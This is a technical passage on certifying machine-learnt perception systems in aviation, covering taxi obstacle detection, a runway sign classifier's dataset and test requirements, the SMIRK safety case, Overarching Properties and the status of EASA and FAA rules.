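In *Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms*, Brown (2025) uses a theoretical system that classifies obstacles in camera images and alerts the crew during taxi. The system is meant to reduce incursions and the cost of aircraft grounded after an incident. Brown proposes a method for reaching the level of confidence that development assurance requires, and considers how operators would rely on the system and monitor it in service.

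Many obstacles that damage aircraft are ordinary objects that are slightly out of place. A baggage cart that is harmless two metres beyond the wingtip could ground the aircraft for weeks if it were two metres closer. An alerting system has to compare the object's position with the path of the wings, because a correct label such as "cart" does not show whether a wing will hit it.

Supervised classification, which Brown's example uses, also works best for kinds of object that were in the training data. A fallen ladder may match none of them. Developers can add an "unknown" category, as Daedalean does, but the network still has to detect the object.

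Rule 25.1309 classifies failures by their effect on the aircraft and its occupants, which makes it hard to apply to people on the ground. If an aircraft hits a ground worker at walking pace, everyone on board may be unharmed, so a strict reading of the rule could assign a low severity to a failure that kills someone. An applicant would need to agree with the authority on how to classify harm to people outside the aircraft.

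### The EASA and Boeing auto-taxi case

Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, a use case in EASA's concept paper, receives the controller's spoken clearance, reads it back by radio and plans a route. Once the crew confirms the route, the system operates the thrust, steering and brakes. When it detects an obstacle, it stops the aircraft, follows the obstacle or goes around it.

According to EASA, the system detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and Boeing will add cameras to classify them. This combination suits unknown objects because lidar can detect something solid 60 metres ahead and measure its distance directly, even if no network recognises it. Classifying the object with cameras helps determine what to do next, since the aircraft might follow another taxiing aircraft but should not wait behind a parked cart. Boeing describes the learnt part as a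 perception subsystem that detects and classifies objects and markings, and passes the results to a separate control subsystem.

The pilot who would normally taxi the aircraft monitors the system instead, and can override or disconnect it at any time. EASA classifies the system as Level 2A, where it carries out a set task while the crew keeps full authority. The system also reads back clearances without asking the crew, which is a feature of the next level, 2B, but EASA reasons that one such feature should not change the classification of the whole system.

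The level describes how people and machine share authority, not how dangerous a failure would be. EASA's description assigns no severities or assurance levels. Boeing began with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which models the aircraft, crew and controllers as feedback loops to find commands that would be unsafe in a given situation. This can reveal hazards in which no part has failed, such as a turn that correctly follows an outdated airport map. The analysis does not produce failure probabilities, so a quantitative safety objective would still need a calculation like Pai's.

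### A head-on aircraft and a crossing vehicle

A monitoring pilot may not have time to intervene if the system misses an obstacle. Suppose a truck emerges from behind a parked aircraft, 40 metres to the side of the taxiway's centre line, and drives towards the line at 30 km/h. It reaches the line in 4.8 seconds. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots, the limit in EASA's use case, covers 74 metres in that time, so it would hit the truck if it was that far from the crossing point when the truck emerged.

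The AEBS timing formula still applies, with the time to collision replacing the time to reach the sign. The table assumes hard braking at 3 m/s² and a pilot reaction time of three seconds. The head-on cases start at two kilometres and allow the pilot 12.5 seconds.

| Encounter | Time to collision (s) | Time needed to respond (s) | Time left to detect (s) | Images at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
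| Light aircraft head-on, 100 knots each | 19.4 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 69 |
| Light aircraft head-on, 150 knots each | 13.0 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Truck, taxiing at 30 knots, pilot brakes | 4.8 | 5.6 | None | 0 |
| Truck, taxiing at 30 knots, immediate automatic braking | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Truck, taxiing at 10 knots, pilot brakes | 4.8 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 9 |

Other aircraft are difficult to detect in the air mainly because they look small in the camera image. Through Daedalean's camera, a six-metre truck appearing on the ground would be about 150 pixels long, more than ten times the width of a light aircraft two kilometres away. On the ground, the difficulty is the short time available to stop. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react cannot stop in time even if the system detects the obstacle instantly, so the crew's ability to override the system does not protect the aircraft in this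 case. The system has to brake by itself, despite the risk of unwanted stops.

The truck also appears 28 degrees to the side of the aircraft's path and stays at that angle until the collision, unless one of them changes speed or direction. If the aircraft is taxiing at 10 knots, the limit for turns, the angle is 58 degrees. The first runway sign classifier had to cover only 20 degrees to each side, so a camera with that view would never show the truck. A manufacturer therefore could not turn a sign detector into an obstacle detector just by retraining its network.

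### Manufacturers' taxi trials

Boeing tested automated taxiing in 2025 on a single-engined Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California. According to Boeing (2025), engineers in a trailer typed in the controller's instructions and sent them to the aircraft, where the crew either followed them by hand or let the system steer. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, links the tests to the EASA project, named BEACON in an EASA conference agenda (2025).

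The team simulated normal airport activity because the site was quiet. This was a sensible start, but it probably provided little evidence of how well the sensors detect real trucks and people. Boeing was still analysing the data in June 2025, and said only that it might run tests on a commercial jetliner.

Airbus began on the ground with Optimate, an electric truck with a replica A350 cockpit. Its equipment included lidar, external cameras, satellite positioning and inertial sensors (Airbus, 2024). The company planned to demonstrate automated taxiing on an A350-1000 test aircraft in the last quarter of 2024 (Airbus, 2024). After truck tests at Paris Charles de Gaulle, Button reported in *Aerospace America* that it was still unclear whether the taxiing and anti-collision software would move to an aircraft.

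The truck completed 250 hours of testing at three airports, including the busy Charles de Gaulle. Airbus did not share the initial results or its measures of success with Button. If the software made no dangerous errors, 250 hours of testing would support an error rate below about one in 80 hours. Even the limit for minor failures is far stricter, at one in 1,000 hours.

Airbus (2026) listed lower crew workload during taxi among the aims of DragonFly, a demonstrator project it launched in 2020. Lower workload is a benefit, but a workload test does not measure how well the detector performs. For a safety assessment, the manufacturers would need to publish how many obstacles their systems encountered, how many they missed, and how often they stopped or warned unnecessarily.

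## The assurance evidence: data, development process and standards

To get the AEBS approved, a manufacturer would have to show the authority that the finished system meets its requirements, including a recall of at least 0.9, meaning the detector finds the sign in at least nine out of ten images that contain one. A single good test score does not prove this, because the score depends on which images the developer used and whether they also influenced the training. The computer on the aircraft may also give different answers from the one in the laboratory.

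Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, list the evidence they consider necessary for a learnt component. The team works at NASA's Ames Research Center and includes Pai and Schumann. By evidence they mean a product of development, such as a test report, together with a statement that somebody can check. Their list covers:

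- requirements for the intended function, the safety constraints and the operating environment
- the choice of learning algorithm and the model's design and complexity
- the model's performance during development, after development, and in the form that runs on the aircraft
- the conversion of the model into that form
- its integration into the component and then into the larger system
- the verification and validation of all of these

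The data must also be representative, relevant, complete and accurate. The NASA team leaves the amount of evidence needed at each assurance level to a later revision. An applicant can therefore use the list to find a missing document, but not to decide whether, for example, 5,000 test images are enough.

The next table follows the recall requirement through the development of the AEBS.

| Step | What the applicant shows | What could undermine it |
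|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The images cover the approach from 85 to 66 metres in all intended conditions | All the signs are close to the camera |
| Training | Recall is at least 0.9 on validation images, at a fixed confidence threshold | A low threshold raises recall but causes false alerts |
| Test | Recall is at least 0.9 on images that played no part in development | Developers retrain after seeing the test results |
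| Implementation | The flight computer gives the same answers, in time | Rounding changes some answers, or they arrive late |
| System test | The system fails to confirm fewer than two signs in 10,000 | Misses cluster at the same signs |

### Dataset requirements

For the 2023 version of the runway sign classifier, Dmitriev and colleagues wrote explicit requirements for the images.

| Property | Required values |
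|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego |
| Weather | Fair, rain, snow, fog |
| Time of day | Dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk |
| Distance to the sign | 10–12, 12–14 and 14–16 metres |
| Camera height above the ground | 1.0–1.3, 1.3–1.6 and 1.6–1.9 metres |
| Camera's sideways distance from the sign's centre line | 0–0.7, 0.7–1.4 and 1.4–2 metres |

The developers tagged each image with the requirements it served, and their software charted how many images covered each requirement. These charts can show that a dataset has no fog, for example, but they may not show that all the fog is at one airport in the afternoon, because the dataset is required to include each value but not each combination of values. There are 1,296 combinations, and the 500 simulated images for the first network could cover at most 39% of them.

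The AEBS has to make its decision when it is between about 85 and 66 metres from the sign, so it could not use this dataset. In a picture 128 pixels wide that covers 20 degrees to each side, a sign one metre high is about 18 pixels high at 10 metres, 11 at 16 metres and two at 85 metres. The camera would need an image about 680 pixels wide to show as much detail at 85 metres as this picture does at 16.

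The other values would also need to change. A sideways distance of at most two metres means the camera is heading almost straight for the sign, but many real signs stand well to the side of the taxiway. A camera height of one to two metres might suit a light aircraft, but an airliner's cockpit is much higher. The list also omits night, dirty lenses and faded signs.

An applicant would also have to state how common each condition is. Snow at San Diego, for example, is easy to simulate but almost never happens. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.96 in fair weather and 0.80 in rain, snow and fog. If the test images are split equally among the four weather types, the overall recall is 0.84 and the detector fails. But if 90% of real approaches are in fair weather, its recall in service is 0.944 and it passes. As with low sun, a good average can hide too many misses in bad weather, so the applicant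 also needs a separate result for each condition.

### Simulated and real images

For their earlier level D study, Dmitriev and colleagues found no public collection of airport sign images, so they generated their own. A script chose a sign from the FlightGear simulator's database, placed the camera at a random distance, sideways offset and heading, and saved the picture with a label giving the sign's position. An ordinary laptop produced about 30 labelled images a minute. At that rate, generating the 26,393 images that Pai's formula requires would take about 15 hours, although images of the same few signs would not be independent.

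Real images took much more work. The team selected about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube and labelled them by hand.

Automatic labels can also be wrong. One of the most common causes of the network's test failures was an error in the simulation setup that put the labelled box slightly out of place. This can lower the measured recall, because a correct detection may count as a miss. The other common cause was a shortage of training images for a particular condition.

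Simulators are probably least reliable for measuring false alerts. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) developed a pedestrian braking system for a simulated car and concluded in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that synthetic data particularly limits the validity of negative examples, meaning images without the object. A simulated airport contains only what somebody has modelled, so it may have accurate No Entry signs but few of the red panels, advertisements and parked vehicles that a detector could mistake for one. An AEBS developer could use simulation to fill gaps in the training data, but should measure false alerts on recordings from real airports.

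The right proportion of real test images is unsettled, and according to Dmitriev and colleagues, current certification practice does not prescribe one. Whatever the proportion, the applicant should report results on real images separately from the rest.

### The level D study

The level D study covers the flight-bag variant of the classifier, which only informs the pilot. Dmitriev and colleagues wanted to find out whether a developer could meet the existing software standard, DO-178C, with a neural network. Their main idea was to treat the training images as part of the software's requirements, since the images largely determine what the network does. They reviewed the images for accuracy and consistency, as developers would review written requirements.

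The developers divided the 500 simulated images into 275 for training, 75 for validation and 150 for testing. Validation images are for choosing settings, such as the learning rate, while test images are supposed to measure the result. A detection counted as correct if the network named the right class of sign and its box overlapped the true box by more than 50%. The requirement was 95%, and the network scored more than 99% on the simulated and real test images together. The developers call this figure precision, but they divided the correct detections by the number of signs present, which is recall, the same kind of measure as the AEBS requirement of 0.9.

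The number of images is less of a problem than it seems. If each of the roughly 200 test images contained one sign, a score above 99% means the detector missed at most one. Even if that miss was in one of the 50 real images, a true miss rate above about 9% on similar images would be unlikely.

More seriously, the test images influenced development. The network initially did worse on them than on the validation images. The developers examined the failures, corrected the data, enlarged the dataset from 100 to 500 images and repeated the cycle until the network passed. This is a good way to improve a network, but the final score then partly measures how well the developers fixed the failures they had seen. They also used the real images for further training after testing, so those images cannot test the final version. An AEBS applicant would need another set of images that the developers had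 not seen.

The robustness test was also lenient. It contained signs in poor light or poor visibility, and objects with text that were not airport signs. The network passed on a poorly visible sign if it either detected the sign correctly or reported nothing, so a network that never reported anything would have scored 100%. This criterion makes sense for conditions in which the system is not meant to work, but it does not measure recall in those conditions.

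The team considered 11 of DO-178C's level D development and verification objectives relevant and addressed eight of them. The other three concern the software architecture, loading the program onto the target computer and checking that it works there, and the team expects conventional methods to cover them. It concludes that a developer can meet all the necessary objectives, which is plausible because level D does not require developers to trace low-level requirements or show that tests execute all the code. But a developer could meet every objective without showing that the system confirms enough signs. The study contains no formal safety assessment, so its 95% figure does not come from a failure budget.

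### Learning assurance and the flight computer

EASA calls its development process for machine learning "learning assurance". The process is meant to find and correct errors in the data and the training, which conventional software assurance does not cover. EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, presents it as one part of a trustworthy system, alongside safety assessment, human factors and measures to reduce any remaining risk.

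Conventional development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V, so the process has the shape of a W:

1. Developers write the requirements, collect and check the data, and train the model.
2. They verify the trained model with test data.
3. They convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft.
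4. They verify the converted model, integrate it with the rest of the system, and check the result against the original requirements.

The peak in the middle of the W is step 2. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that this step lets developers test the model before the flight hardware is available. If the AEBS detector reaches a recall of only 0.8, they can collect more images and retrain it at little cost.

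A good result in step 2 applies only to the model on the laboratory computer. Developers often store a network's weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster on a small computer, and this can change some of its outputs. Suppose it lowers the AEBS detector's recall from 0.90 to 0.87. The binomial formula then gives about 2.7 failures per 10,000 signs, more than the two allowed.

The simplest check is to run the same test images on the PC and the flight computer and compare the outputs one by one. Developers don't need labels to find differences, so they can use a very large number of recordings. They should also count an output that arrives too late as a miss. A detector with perfect accuracy on the PC would fail the requirement if the flight computer delivered one output in five after the deadline.

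The system test then uses complete approaches with the real camera, the confirmation rule and the cockpit warning. In this test the applicant has to meet the limit for whole signs, which takes about 15,000 approaches without a failure. Recall still helps to diagnose problems. If recall is still 0.95 but too many signs go unconfirmed, the misses are probably clustered. If recall has fallen, the developers should look first at the camera and the converted network.

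### SMIRK, a complete safety case for a car

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Borg and colleagues published one for the machine-learnt part of SMIRK, their pedestrian emergency braking system. They followed AMLAS, a framework from the University of York. It has six stages, from setting the scope of the argument to deployment, and requires 34 documents and other products.

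SMIRK is designed for very simple conditions, in which the car drives on a rural road on a clear day at up to 70 km/h, without other traffic, and meets at most one pedestrian. A radar detects an object, and if a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, which the developers call a safety cage, rejects images that look unlike the training data. It compresses and reconstructs each image, and a poor reconstruction suggests the image is unfamiliar.

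The hazards resemble those of the AEBS. SMIRK can miss a pedestrian, which may be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It can also brake for no reason, which the driver has almost no chance to counteract. The developers derived measurable requirements from these hazards and tested the network on 208,884 simulated images.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
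| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Miss rate, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 80 m | None | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The safety cage removed most false positives but made the system miss pedestrians in 14 times as many images. In the last row, the written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the developers judged the result against a limit of 3%. SMIRK with its safety cage meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. An independent assessor would probably find such an error quickly, which is a good reason to publish safety cases.

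The sequences are also direct evidence that misses cluster. If misses by the detector alone were independent, about 0.002% of the five-image sequences would have contained two or more. The actual share was about 70 times higher. Most of these misses occurred when the pedestrian was partly outside the picture, which naturally lasts for several images.

The safety cage's own errors were even more concentrated. Of the 2,762 misses it added over all distances, 92% involved the same simulated figure, a male construction worker. The training images contained no construction worker, so the cage may have rejected him because of his unfamiliar clothes. SMIRK is also designed to keep rejecting an object after the first rejection, which turns one error into a long run of misses. In the AEBS, a similar check could block every image of an unusual but genuine sign.

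The developers kept their datasets strictly separate. A company that had not trained the model carried out the final verification, using human figures absent from the training images. This is a much stronger approach than that of the level D study, which reused test images. However, the 208,884 images show only three different people, so they provide little evidence of how the detector would handle the variety of pedestrians on real roads.

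In the system tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but it still hit the pedestrian in the two that began with the pedestrian only 15 and 20 metres ahead. It never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes in 13 other scenarios. It also passed when the developers varied the numerical values in the scenarios by up to 10%. Counting the varied versions, SMIRK detected the pedestrian in all 50 pedestrian scenarios, which supports a failure rate below about 6% per encounter, while the AEBS limit is 0.02%.

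Borg and colleagues also set SMIRK's requirements without a failure budget. They took the required accuracy of 93% from an example in AMLAS and checked that their system could achieve it. The safety case therefore gives good evidence on whether SMIRK meets its requirements, but much less on whether they are strict enough. An AEBS applicant could copy its structure but would have to derive the numerical requirements from the severity of each failure condition, as Pai does.

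### Overarching Properties

Overarching Properties are another way to organise the argument. The FAA and NASA are considering them as an alternative to existing standards for software that those standards cannot cover. The applicant has to show that the product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want from the system.
- **Correctness:** the implementation behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
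- **Innocuity:** anything in the implementation that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

For the AEBS, Intent would include the reasons for choosing a recall of 0.9 and a dataset that starts at 85 metres. Correctness would include the test results from the laboratory and the flight computer. Innocuity would cover anything else the network may have learnt, such as a tendency to react to red panels.

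In a July 2026 report for the FAA, GE engineers apply the approach to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate neural network, which estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A flight management system combines the three estimates and instructs the autopilot. Losing the steering or steering wrongly would be catastrophic, so they assigned the system level A. They had previously tried the approach on a level D system.

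Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements. The GE team instead asks the applicant to identify every failure condition of the learnt component and to deal with each one through a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output. The team concedes in a footnote that it is hard to prove such a list complete.

Their example shows how much depends on the other equipment. A single network cannot detect when its answer to an ordinary image is wrong, so the team uses three and requires the flight management system to announce a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. This does not help if the networks make the same mistake, which seems most likely at night, when three similar networks would probably all do worse. In the report's own data, a network trained on all lighting conditions had an average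 squared error of 15.7 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 at other times. Read literally, the requirement also does not apply when two networks agree on a wrong position and only the third is right.

The images for the example came from a simulated camera on the right wing, at a single runway, so they would not support a claim about the cameras on the nose and left wing. The requirements are also incomplete. One requires the network to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway but gives no tolerance for error, so a tester cannot decide whether the network has passed. The team calls some of its requirements notional, and the report is meant to develop the argument rather than approve a system.

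The GE team insists that developers must not see the data used for the final qualification, and that the people who carry out the qualification must not use the development data. This separation would have improved the level D study. SMIRK largely met this condition.

The SMIRK case contains detailed test results but no calculation of how rare a failure must be. The runway alignment report starts from catastrophic failure conditions but contains no evidence that the network avoids them. It lists as an open question how to quantify a learnt model's failure probability as engineers do for a sensor, the problem Pai's calculation addresses. For the AEBS, an applicant could use Overarching Properties to connect the hazards to the requirements, and the AMLAS or NASA list to check that no document is missing.

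### Rules and standards in late 2026

No dedicated rule yet sets out how an applicant can get a learnt component approved. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. It was still unpublished in July 2025, and it is unclear whether they have finished it since. The GE report of July 2026 does not cite it, but this is weak evidence because such reports take a long time to prepare. Once the standard is published, an authority would still have to accept it, as it has DO-178C.

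EASA's concept paper is the most detailed guidance available in Europe. EASA says it is not definitive, but allows applicants to use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. The agency can also cite it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how an applicant will deal with an unusual issue in a particular project. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and later editions are meant to cover more advanced automation. A runway alignment system without a pilot would therefore be outside its scope.

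EASA began to turn this guidance into formal rules in November 2025, when it published a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, for consultation. The proposal contains general specifications, and EASA planned a second one to apply them to particular areas of aviation. An applicant can use a proposal to anticipate EASA's rules, but cannot claim compliance with it as a basis for approval.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap, which is a plan rather than a regulation, favours existing standards wherever they work. That suits the camera electronics, the braking controller and the other conventional parts of the AEBS. The applicant and the FAA would have to agree on a method for the network on each project, usually in an issue paper, the American equivalent of a Certification Review Item. The GE report carries a notice that it does not represent FAA policy, so its level A example is not permission to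 build a level A system.

| Document | Status | What an applicant can do with it | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | In force for conventional software | Use it for conventional parts, and propose an adapted version for a network | D in the sign classifier study, C with two networks |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Unpublished in July 2025 | Nothing until an authority accepts it | Not settled |
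| EASA concept paper | Guidance, with a new issue proposed | Agree on objectives for a project | C or D at first |
| EASA rulemaking | Proposed in November 2025 | Prepare for future rules | Not settled |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | Discuss a method with the agency | No general approval at any level |
| Overarching Properties | Research | Propose them as an alternative method | D and A in research examples |

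An AEBS that only warns the crew would be the easiest to approve. If the authority accepted the minor rating, the applicant could propose a level D process based on DO-178C, with the concept paper's objectives for data and training. An AEBS that also brakes would need at least level C and the authority's agreement on the interlock. In both cases, the applicant should agree on the dataset requirements and the sign-level test before collecting images, because changing the distance from 16 to 85 metres afterwards would mean starting the dataset again.
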